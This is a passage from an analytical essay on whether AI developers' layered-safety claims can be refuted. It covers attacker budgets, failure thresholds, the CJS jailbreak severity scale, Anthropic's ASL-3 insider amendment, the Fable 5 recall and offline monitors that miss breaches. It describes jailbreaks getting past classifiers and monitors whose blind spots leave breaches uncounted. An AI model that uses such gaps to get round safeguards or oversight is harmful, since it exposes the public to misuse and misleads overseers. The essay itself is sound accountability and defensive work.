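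With some effort, the developer could turn the same reply into a repair. It could give the testers an exam, publish the score below which it expects people to fail at the task, and admit that its claim about biology graduates in general was wrong. It could then hire new testers who scored below that mark and say in advance what it would do if one of them succeeded.

Now suppose the developer replies instead that a faulty update had switched off the classifiers for some accounts that week. This explanation also comes after the result, but the original claim did specify the classifiers as part of the stack, and the developer can check the explanation. The logs should show the fault, and all the dangerous answers should date from the hours when the classifiers were off. If staff resend the tester's requests with the classifiers on, the classifiers should block them. This last check is fairly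 severe, because poor classifiers would probably let some of the requests through.

Even if every check comes out well, the developer should record the claim as refuted, because it had said that such an attacker would almost certainly fail at any time in the year, and customers use the system as it actually runs. The developer can then make two narrower claims: that the stack resists this attacker while the classifiers are on, and that the classifiers are on for at least 99.9% of traffic. An audit that found 98% would refute the second claim, which is a new way to fail because the old claim gave no figure for coverage.

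The developer still has to decide what it will do if its claims turn out to be false. It might announce that it will hire sixty new testers, claim a limit of one in twenty for the time being, and block all questions on the subject if any tester succeeds or if coverage falls below 99.9%. The reply is a repair only if it includes such a commitment, however well worded its two claims are.

### Judging the claim and not the person

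The main objection to sorting replies into repairs and evasions is that "evasion" sounds like an accusation of dishonesty. Many people who protect a claim in this way believe what they say, and outsiders cannot observe their motives.

Boudry agrees that nobody needs to plan these defences. Psychics who agree to controlled experiments tend to fail and lose their followers, while those who have picked up good excuses for refusing stay in business. The survivors look cunning, although each may be sincere. Something similar could easily happen among AI developers. A company may have to publicly withdraw a precise claim but not a vague one, and others may copy the vague wording because it caused no trouble.

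To answer the four questions, we need to know what the developer wrote, when it wrote it, what it tested afterwards and what it did about the result. We don't need to know its motives, which are a poor guide anyway, because a developer with a lot of money at stake may explain a breach correctly and a sincere engineer may give an empty explanation. *Disruption, self-presentation and defensive tactics at the threshold of learning*, a paper on why people resist disruptive experiences, similarly treats defensiveness as something that people observably do and say, where earlier work had looked for unconscious processes. The questions apply equally to a critic who calls all safeguards useless and explains every failed attack by saying that the testers were not good enough.

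An evasive reply also doesn't show that the safeguards are bad. Popper (1962) remarked that pseudo-science may happen to stumble on the truth. Similarly, a developer that fails all four questions may still have a safe model, but has given no one else a good reason to think so.

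## Claims that do not say who the attacker is or how hard they try

Suppose a developer announces that its model is robust to realistic attempts at misuse. A tester then gets dangerous answers out of it after 60 hours of work, and the developer replies that no real criminal would keep going for that long. A second tester needs only five hours, but she has a degree in machine learning, and the developer says the criminals it worries about lack that training. Later, a biology student succeeds in an afternoon with a technique someone else had posted online, and the developer points out that he didn't find it himself.

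Any of these replies might be fair on its own, but together they exclude the people who succeeded from the class of realistic attackers. If the developer keeps replying this way, it will end up claiming only that its safeguards stop people who can't get past them, which is true of any safeguards.

Claiming to stop every attacker would not help. Herley quotes the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who wrote that a secure system has to withstand every possible attack, even those its defenders don't know about. No AI developer could honestly claim that its stack does. A useful claim has to exclude some attackers, so the questions are whether the developer had a good reason to exclude them and whether others can check which ones it excluded.

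### The sufficiently motivated attacker

Herley gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a vague condition. The phrase is so loose that nobody can convincingly show that a real attacker fits it.

A consultant might say that a sufficiently motivated attacker will break into any company that doesn't use a certain product. A critic finds a company that has gone without the product for ten years and been attacked every day, but has never had a break-in. The consultant replies that those attackers weren't motivated enough. The critic can't show otherwise, because nobody has said how much motivation is enough. The consultant would accept only a successful break-in as evidence of enough motivation, and that would support the consultant's claim.

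An AI developer can use the same phrase to defend its safeguards. If it says that its stack stops everyone except a sufficiently motivated attacker, it can count anyone who gets through as sufficiently motivated, so no breach refutes the claim.

The remedy is to measure an attacker's motivation by something other than success, such as hours worked, money spent or accounts opened. Defining "sufficiently motivated" as spending 200 hours is somewhat arbitrary, but it lets a critic hire someone for 200 hours and show that the attacker was sufficiently motivated. "Determined", "persistent" and "realistic" also need definitions that don't depend on success.

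### One success rate, two verdicts

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, then an attacker who makes n attempts has this chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a stack of safeguards stops 99.9% of attempts, someone who makes 10 attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through. With 100 attempts the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is about 63%. If the developer has set its failure threshold at 5%, its claim to meet that threshold holds only for someone who makes 51 attempts or fewer. A developer thinking of a bored teenager and a critic thinking of a patient terrorist can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same measurement, and they can't settle the disagreement until they agree on how many attempts to assume.

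The number of attackers matters in the same way. If 1,000 people make 10 attempts each, and each person has a 1% chance of succeeding across those attempts, we should expect about ten people to succeed. A developer that quotes the 1% has to say that it is one attacker's chance of success, not the chance that any attacker succeeds.

Attempts are rarely independent, and this can make the formula wrong in either direction. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than it predicts. But suppose one person in 1,000 knows a technique that always works, and nobody else has any chance. The average success rate is still 0.1%, yet an attacker who doesn't know the technique will fail even after 1,000 tries. It is safer to count how many testers have succeeded after 10, 50 and 200 hours, which is also the sort of evidence an effort-based safety case needs.

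### How hard Anthropic's attackers try

Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50.

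That looks robust against someone who gives up after a weekend, but Anthropic considers a more patient attacker when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 40 times the average in the challenge. The comparison is rough because the successful testers were skilled and, unlike a real attacker, had a grader to score their answers. They needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question.

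The ASL-3 standard requires red-teaming to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. In a footnote, Anthropic declines to specify the hours, the level of access or the pass mark, and explains that a principled pass mark depends on how good its monitoring is and how quickly it can respond. This is a fair reason to leave the number out of a general policy, since a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find is of little use if the company blocks it the next day. But by the time Anthropic released a particular model, it knew what monitoring it had and could have published an attacker budget for that release.

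Automated tests don't show how much attacker effort the safeguards can withstand either. Before the release, Anthropic ran about 10,000 prompts based on known jailbreaks, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Generic attacks like these don't show the most an attacker could achieve by adapting to the whole stack of safeguards.

An attacker's budget also includes how long they are willing to keep trying. Anthropic expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. If each day carried an independent 10% chance, someone who looked every day for a month would have a 96% chance of finding one. The real figure would be lower, because such days would tend to come in runs. If an amateur needs help for weeks, as Anthropic expects, one day with a working jailbreak would not be enough. But an amateur might instead get a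 complete plan in a short time and carry it out without the model, and Anthropic has "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis. How reassuring the availability figure is therefore depends largely on how the attacker works.

### Which of Anthropic's limits could serve as excuses

Anthropic announced its focus on universal jailbreaks along with the protections. It chose this focus because the biosecurity specialists it consulted stressed that an AI model would mostly help with long processes.

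This limit makes the claim easier to refute in one respect. Anthropic worries most about a person who uses a universal jailbreak that others have found and published. A novice can use a jailbreak that a brilliant specialist found, so the finder's skill is no reason for Anthropic to dismiss it. By this standard, the biology student who succeeded in September is the central case.

The limit could still serve as an excuse because, as Anthropic acknowledges, universality is a matter of degree. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that works for most questions, but its challenge required answers to all eight. A technique that worked on six would meet the definition but fail the challenge. The "four out of 339" figure may therefore understate how many people found a universal jailbreak as Anthropic defines it. Deciding how complete an answer must be to count is a further difficulty, which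 belongs with the failure threshold.

The restriction to people with basic technical backgrounds is also reasonable, because there are many such people and Anthropic has a separate, higher threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. But the restriction concerns what attackers know about weapons, not how good they are at jailbreaking. Anthropic could fairly discount a case in which a model told an experienced virologist what she already knew, but unusual skill with prompts would not be a reason to discount a breach by a computer science graduate.

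The withheld threat models are more troubling. The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to make a "compelling case" that it has mapped out the ways someone could catastrophically misuse the model. In the public version of its deployment report, Anthropic answers this requirement with a single line saying that the details are internal. It also says that its protection is weaker against approaches to these weapons that it has not focused on. If somebody misused the model through one of those approaches, Anthropic could truthfully reply that it was outside its focus, but outsiders could not check that the approach had been missing from the list beforehand. Anthropic has also sensibly committed to revising its threat models as necessary, but while the list is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a revision was made before or after a breach.

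### The insider amendment

ASL-3 includes a separate standard for protecting the model's weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. Anthropic specifies the attackers much more fully in this standard. It commits to being highly protected against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees, among others. The commitment does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

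Until May 14, 2025, this list explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone with continuous access, or the ability to request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". After the amendment, the standard no longer covered a disgruntled engineer who had such access but no link to any government.

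Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that amateur weapon-makers become dangerous when many people can use a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. The standard also applies to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI system itself.

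The amendment took effect eight days before Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He welcomed the protections and gave Anthropic credit for publishing its changes, but he suspected that the company had not met the old standard, since it would otherwise have had little reason to change it. He conceded that there were innocent explanations. He also noted that outsiders didn't know how many employees had the relevant access, and that a stolen model might spread widely.

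His best point is that the standard's definitions are unclear even about some attackers who remained on the list. Criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If a gang did this to an engineer with access to the weights, Anthropic could call the theft the work of a criminal group, which the standard covers, or an insider risk, which it doesn't.

A later dispute raised a similar problem. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams while keeping its weights in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that such a team at one of these companies could take the weights if an executive supported it. He did not allege that anyone had tried, and he estimated a chance of about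 6% that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, said the company made no exceptions to ASL-3 for cloud providers. When Habryka pressed him, he answered that the May amendment dealt with the concern. Another Anthropic employee also said the scenario was out of scope. Habryka objected that a company's insiders are the people who work there. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people and estimated that, on Anthropic's reading, it covered 2,000 to 3,000. The employee cited a US government definition to support the wider reading, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. The employee later admitted that they had been thinking of authorised access all along and did not know why the policy was worded differently.

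Anthropic wrote the exclusion months before Habryka's challenge, not in response to it. But if careful readers can't agree whether a term covers dozens of people or thousands, the company can choose a reading after it hears the objection. The employee promised to press for clearer text, but also concluded that so much detail in the policy was probably unwise, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter. The employee may be right, but a vaguer list would have given Habryka nothing to check.

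### Secrecy as a reason for vagueness

Publishing some parts of an attacker model can help attackers, so a developer may object to describing its attackers at all. For example, a list of the weapons and methods that most worry biosecurity experts could give somebody ideas. The attacker's education, hours, money and number of accounts are much less sensitive. Attackers might use a published budget to decide how long to persist, but Anthropic has already disclosed that its challenge took the winners at least 33 hours and that it pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.

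If parts of the attacker model are too sensitive to publish, a developer can show the full attacker model to an outside reviewer before release. If a breach occurs, the reviewer announces only whether it fell within the model. Anthropic already has some of the arrangements for this. In 2025 it said it planned to share its list of worrying capabilities with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It has since made rules for outside review of its risk reports, and the public versions must show where material has been removed. Under a July 2026 change, different reviewers may read different unredacted sections, as long as at least one of them evaluates each part. But if one reviewer reads the attacker model and another reads the red-teaming results, neither can easily tell whether the testers resembled the attacker, so at least one person should read both.

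A developer can also commit to an attacker model in advance without revealing it. It adds some random characters to the text to prevent guessing, then runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. It publishes the string, from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. After a breach, the developer gives a reviewer the text, including the random characters, and the reviewer repeats the procedure and checks that the strings match. A match shows that the developer has not narrowed the attacker model since publishing the string, though the model may still be a bad one.

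### Applying the four questions

A claim about "realistic" or "sufficiently motivated" attackers fails all four questions if the developer uses it in the same way as the claim at the start of this section. It fails them for the same reasons as the earlier excuse that a successful tester was unusually gifted.

Anthropic's published limits are much better. The company announced them in advance, and a public universal jailbreak that left the model's abilities intact would clearly count against its claim. Its answer to the fourth question is weaker. Anthropic promises an investigation and "appropriate corrective action within 30 days" if it learns of a change that materially weakens its argument, but it lists specific responses only as possibilities. These limits are a legitimate scope, but they still lack a budget. The secret threat models are harder to judge because outsiders can't answer the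 first three questions about them. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, but until an independent reviewer can answer those questions, nobody else should treat a breach as out of scope just because the company says it is.

The insider amendment came before any known theft, and Anthropic published both the change and its reasons. But the amendment removed one way the claim could fail and added no other. Anthropic did not say in its explanation whether it had met the old standard, and the published record doesn't settle the question. This matters because, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund explains, the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

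## Claims that do not say what counts as failure

Every stack of safeguards will eventually let something through, so a layered-safety claim is compatible with some breaches. If the developer doesn't say how many breaches, or how serious, would count as failure, the claim is compatible with any number of them and nothing can refute it. This is true even if the developer specifies exactly how much time and money the attacker has.

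### What a threshold has to fix

The full form of the claim gives the failure threshold as a single number, p. Before anyone can compare a test result with p, the developer has to specify the unit, severity, rate, period and consequence.

A failure can mean a miss by one layer or a breach of them all. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran about 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and about 30 got past its classifiers. That is about 30 failures if each miss counts, but there might be none if only breaches count, because the model might still have refused to answer. The choice of what to count can matter a great deal. In one study, counting escalated cases (those a layer hands on for further review) as misses reversed five conclusions.

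Most arguments start over how severe a failure must be to count. In 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted useful information on chemistry and explosives, among other subjects, from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities such as developing bioweapons. That standard is sensible and close to one Anthropic used in 2025, but "meaningful" is vague enough that people could easily disagree about whether the next case meets it.

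A breach rate needs a denominator, because ten breaches are a worse result if 20 people tried than if 20,000 did. It also needs a fixed time period. Without one, the total can only grow, and a developer can restart the count whenever it fixes something.

Finally, the developer has to say what it will do when the threshold is crossed, because a threshold makes no difference if nobody acts on reports that it has been crossed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give an example in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

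The table compares the wording of Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard with an invented threshold for the earlier example of testers and eight dangerous questions.

| Part | ASL-3 deployment standard | Invented threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attackers "consistently elicit information" | A tester gets answers to all eight questions past every layer |
| Severity | The information "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm | Two biologists who don't know where the answers came from judge them usable |
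| Rate | "Highly unlikely" | One success among sixty testers is enough |
| Period | Review on a "reasonable cadence" | Any test in the year after release |
| Consequence | Remedy compromises "promptly enough" | Block the subject until sixty new testers have all failed |

### How many breaches would contradict "robust"?

The ASL-3 standard requires safeguards that make the developer "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic said it believed it met this requirement for Claude Opus 4.

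One breach would not contradict that claim. Anthropic's bug bounty and other red-teaming had already revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said that "no classifier is perfect". Ten breaches probably wouldn't contradict it either, if Anthropic had fixed each within days, because the standard allows for breaches that are fixed promptly. A hundred in a month would look bad, but it is unclear from the published wording whether that would count as failure.

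The standard's fifth criterion rightly requires Anthropic to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show the system is within the accepted range of risk. In its public report, Anthropic answers this criterion by listing offline monitoring, the bug bounty and threat intelligence. These are ways of gathering evidence, but the list doesn't include the findings that would count as failure.

The closest to a numerical threshold for failure is Anthropic's expectation that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most one day in five, or about 73 days a year. If outsiders found them online on 150 days in a year, the expectation would be wrong. But Anthropic did not say that it would then stop calling its safeguards robust.

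### Heads the stack works, tails no layer is perfect

Without a threshold for failure, a developer can defend its claim whether or not a later layer catches a breach. Suppose a user gets past the real-time classifier and obtains two dangerous answers. If the offline monitor flags the account the next morning, the developer can say that defence in depth worked because a later layer caught what an earlier one had missed. If the monitor flags nothing and a journalist finds the answers a month later, the developer can say that it uses several layers because none is perfect.

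Both statements are true. The trouble is that the developer treats the catch as good news and the failure to catch as no news, and the rules of probability don't allow this. Let C be the claim that the monitor is good and E the event that it catches the breach. Then

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

Our present confidence in C is a weighted average of the confidence we would have after a catch and after a failure, so if a catch would raise it, a failure must lower it.

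Suppose we are 70% confident that the monitor catches nine breaches in ten, and think that otherwise it catches only five in ten. One catch should raise our confidence to 81%, while one failure should cut it to 32%. The failure changes our confidence more because a good monitor would rarely fail. Good and poor monitors are both imperfect, so saying "no layer is perfect" gives us no reason to ignore how often each would fail.

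The cure is for the developer to announce in advance that the monitor catches nine in ten within, say, 48 hours. Seven failures in the next ten breaches would then refute it. (The count can include only breaches that somebody detects, which is a serious problem of its own.)

### The recall of Fable 5

In June 2026 the lack of an agreed threshold hurt Anthropic. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards around an underlying model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

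The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model past its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. It said that narrow jailbreaks, which unblock only some specific behaviour, work on every safeguard in the industry, and that somebody will probably find a universal one eventually. It added, "We stand by this defense in depth strategy."

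Anthropic had said much the same at launch, so it did not invent this explanation afterwards. But if it expects both narrow and universal jailbreaks, finding either does not count against the strategy. The statement does make some claims that could turn out false: universal jailbreaks would be "very expensive to produce", monitoring would detect successful attacks quickly, and the remaining risk would be comparable to that of models already on the market. But Anthropic did not say how expensive, how quickly, or how it would measure comparable risk.

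The government was no clearer, since its letter, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic objected that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases. That is a good objection if every safeguard has narrow jailbreaks, because a test that every model fails doesn't distinguish safer models from less safe ones. Neither side had a published rule for what would justify a recall, and such a rule might have protected both Anthropic and the public.

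The government lifted the controls on June 30. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic observed that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed one.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic published a fuller draft in early July under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

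- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if attackers need expertise to pick out the few good answers from many bad ones.
- *Breadth* is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
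- *Ease of weaponisation* concerns the effort and the skill with language models that someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The graders add the scores and convert the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour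 across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a tutorial-style example of a common database attack is CJS-0.

Graders may raise the calculated level, for instance if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other known problems, but they may never lower it. A developer therefore can't reduce an embarrassing CJS-3 by calling the case atypical.

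The developer could still give low scores on the axes to begin with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rubrics, and look better if they understate the severity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and they write that developers listen to its findings but contest how severe they are. They support the CJS scale, and want independent experts to hear appeals and developers to publish how often they overrule those experts.

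Even a perfect severity scale would supply only one of the five parts of a threshold. The CJS scale sets no limit on how many CJS-3 jailbreaks a year are compatible with calling a model safe. Anthropic partly specifies a consequence by proposing to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class.

### The same behaviour, years apart

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It first imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool or model can, and the jailbreak gets a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero and the rating drops to CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Anthropic points out that the model did the same thing in both cases and only the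 baseline changed.

There is a good argument for letting the definition of failure change over time, because the harm a jailbreak does depends on what attackers could have done without it. This matters especially in computer security, where people keep finding and fixing flaws. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the related point that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

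Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on this kind of comparison. The company tested less capable models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified. Every model it tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of the flaws. This was a fair use of the argument because others can repeat the tests. Anthropic also compared Fable 5 with models that existed at the time of the breach, so later progress did not help its case.

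We can still learn about a layer from a harmless miss, however. Anthropic says that the Amazon technique reached only into the "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It is worth finding out whether a technique that gets past a classifier there would also work on more harmful requests, but a zero for capability gain ends the scoring before anyone considers breadth. A developer should therefore record the miss even when its severity is zero. Anthropic did respond to this one by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests.

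The more serious objection is that a moving baseline can hide a past failure. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to reveal an unknown flaw in March, and the developer doesn't grade the jailbreak until November, when several other models can find the same flaw. The draft scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment, so the jailbreak could score zero even though people were exposed to the risk from March onwards. The developer may even have moved the baseline by releasing a better model of its own in the summer.

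A whole industry can move the baseline in the same way. If each new model lets attackers do 10% more than the best existing one, and every developer considers 10% tolerable, attackers can do 2.6 times as much after ten releases (1.1¹⁰), although no developer has crossed a threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". It also warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum, whose members are the developers, leaves open the question of which baseline to use.

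Some developers specify a date for the baseline. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle tier of biological and chemical risk covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The baseline for the lowest cyberattack tier is "publicly available resources", with no date.

Graders can resolve much of this conflict by keeping two scores. The first compares the jailbreak with the tools available on the day of the breach, and graders may not revise it because the tools have since changed. It helps them judge whether the developer's claim was true. The second compares the jailbreak with today's tools and helps the developer decide what to fix first. Under this system, Log4Shell would not affect this year's priorities, but its December 2021 rating would stay on the record.

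### What a test with no failures can show

Once a developer has named a rate, it has to find out whether the stack meets it. If the chance of a breach is p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a breach, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. That is why the earlier example paired sixty testers with a limit of one in twenty. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a single breach.

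The trials have to resemble the attacks that the claim is about, and they have to be independent. Testing 30,000 rewordings of one jailbreak is closer to running one trial than 30,000.

Insisting on zero breaches can be too strict. If the true rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the permitted rate, a test with 30,000 trials has a 63% chance of producing at least one breach. The developer could plan a larger test that allows one breach, which takes about 47,000 trials. It has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because if it keeps adding trials after each breach until the result looks acceptable, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

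The same arithmetic applies to hours of work. Before Fable 5's release, testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours and discoveries come at a steady rate, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. But 100 attackers who work for 100 hours each put in 10,000 hours, so the result is compatible with an average of up to ten discoveries. This is probably too pessimistic, since the testers were presumably better than most attackers, but if even one attacker finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, others can use it.

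### Would numbers be falsely precise?

Companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which critics say contain few numbers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable conditions, even qualitative ones. The scores involve judgement, as the researchers acknowledge, and cover only companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do.

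The study's benchmark comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025), which asks developers to state the probability and severity of harm they will accept per unit of time. For example, a developer could set a limit on the chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario in words and limit its probability.

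Evidence that a model is below a threshold is also hard to check. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that red-teaming summaries almost never include the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. A reader who learns that testers found "no uplift above threshold" can't tell how high the threshold was.

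The developers answer, in effect, that such numbers would be falsely precise. Frontier Model Forum explains that nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on past rates of component failure. AI developers have no such record, and when they do give numbers, they often get them by consulting experts. A separate Frontier Model Forum paper, *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that a model's capabilities are currently easier to measure than risk is. Anthropic has a similar preference. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found Anthropic's risk indicators mostly qualitative and noted that the company liked the flexibility of arguing each case.

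This answer is persuasive for the yearly probability of a catastrophe, because a figure of 1 in 100,000 based on a dozen experts' guesses would look like a measurement and might make people overconfident. The answer is much less persuasive for breaches in a test, because a developer can count how many of its sixty testers succeeded.

A threshold can also be useful without being an estimate. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour lets drivers know when the police may stop them, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. It does not imply that 51 is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues add that a company without a stated limit still has one, implied by the safeguards it chose to install. But outsiders can't see that limit or notice when it gets weaker.

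Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and let others decide how much is acceptable. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable. A company that publishes a limit has still chosen it alone, but legislators and voters then have a definite limit that they can reject.

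OpenAI's framework partly specifies what would count as failure. It defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but it gives no acceptable probability and relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a risk tier. OpenAI also commits to documenting why the risks of a release are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". If it published those conditions before each release, outsiders could check whether they had occurred.

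### Applying the four questions to thresholds

The claim "robust to persistent attempts" does badly. Anthropic chose the wording before any breach of the released system, but it doesn't specify how much failure would refute the claim, so the answer to the first question is no. A developer that responds to a breach by saying no layer is perfect adds no new way for its claim to fail, and never has to record the claim as refuted. Anthropic gets some credit on the fourth question for its general promise of corrective action.

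OpenAI's framework gives a firmer answer to the fourth question. Under the framework, the company does not deploy a model until its remaining risk is acceptable, adding safeguards if needed, so a bad enough result would have to change a decision. But the framework doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the answer to the first question is again no, and outsiders can't tell which results would stop a release.

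A developer could use the CJS scale to define failure clearly. For example, it could claim that outsiders will find no more than one jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher in the year after release, and say what it will restrict if they find two. For the record to remain valid, the developer would have to rate each jailbreak against the tools available when it was found, and let an outsider check the rating.

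## Safeguard monitoring that also counts its own failures

A limit on the number of breaches is useful only if somebody can count them. The developer has to do most of the counting, because a person who gets dangerous answers out of a model has no reason to report it. To count breaches, the developer relies on its own monitoring, which is one of the layers whose performance is in question.

In its account of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described offline monitoring both as "an important backstop" behind the real-time classifiers and as a way to assess how often people get past them. The account's table of requirements lists offline monitoring under both "defense in depth" and "monitoring". Both uses are sensible, but if the monitor can't detect a certain kind of breach, the backstop fails and the breach is also missing from the count.

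Anthropic also uses monitoring to estimate how often its classifiers block legitimate requests. It can check this estimate independently because blocked users complain and Anthropic collects their feedback, whereas no one complains when a harmful request gets through.

### What the record leaves out

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of breaches that it detects. If staff have weeded out the false alarms, then

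reported breaches = true breaches × monitor sensitivity

Here is what can happen over two years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True breaches | 100 | 200 |
| Monitor sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| Reported breaches | 90 | 60 |
| Unreported breaches | 10 | 140 |

Breaches have doubled, and the number that nobody knows about has risen from 10 to 140, yet the developer could truthfully announce that reported breaches had fallen by a third. Nobody can tell this from the reports alone, because they fall whether breaches or sensitivity decline. Sensitivity could drop this far if attackers switched to a technique that the monitor doesn't recognise, or if the developer launched a product that the monitor doesn't cover.

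The record can also suggest that breaches are rising when they are not. If breaches stay at 100 and the developer improves its monitor from catching 30% of them to catching 90%, reports triple from 30 to 90. A manager whose bonus depended on keeping reported breaches low would have a reason not to make the improvement.

An empty record is weaker evidence than it looks. A monitor with a 30% chance of detecting each breach will miss all of five independent breaches 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

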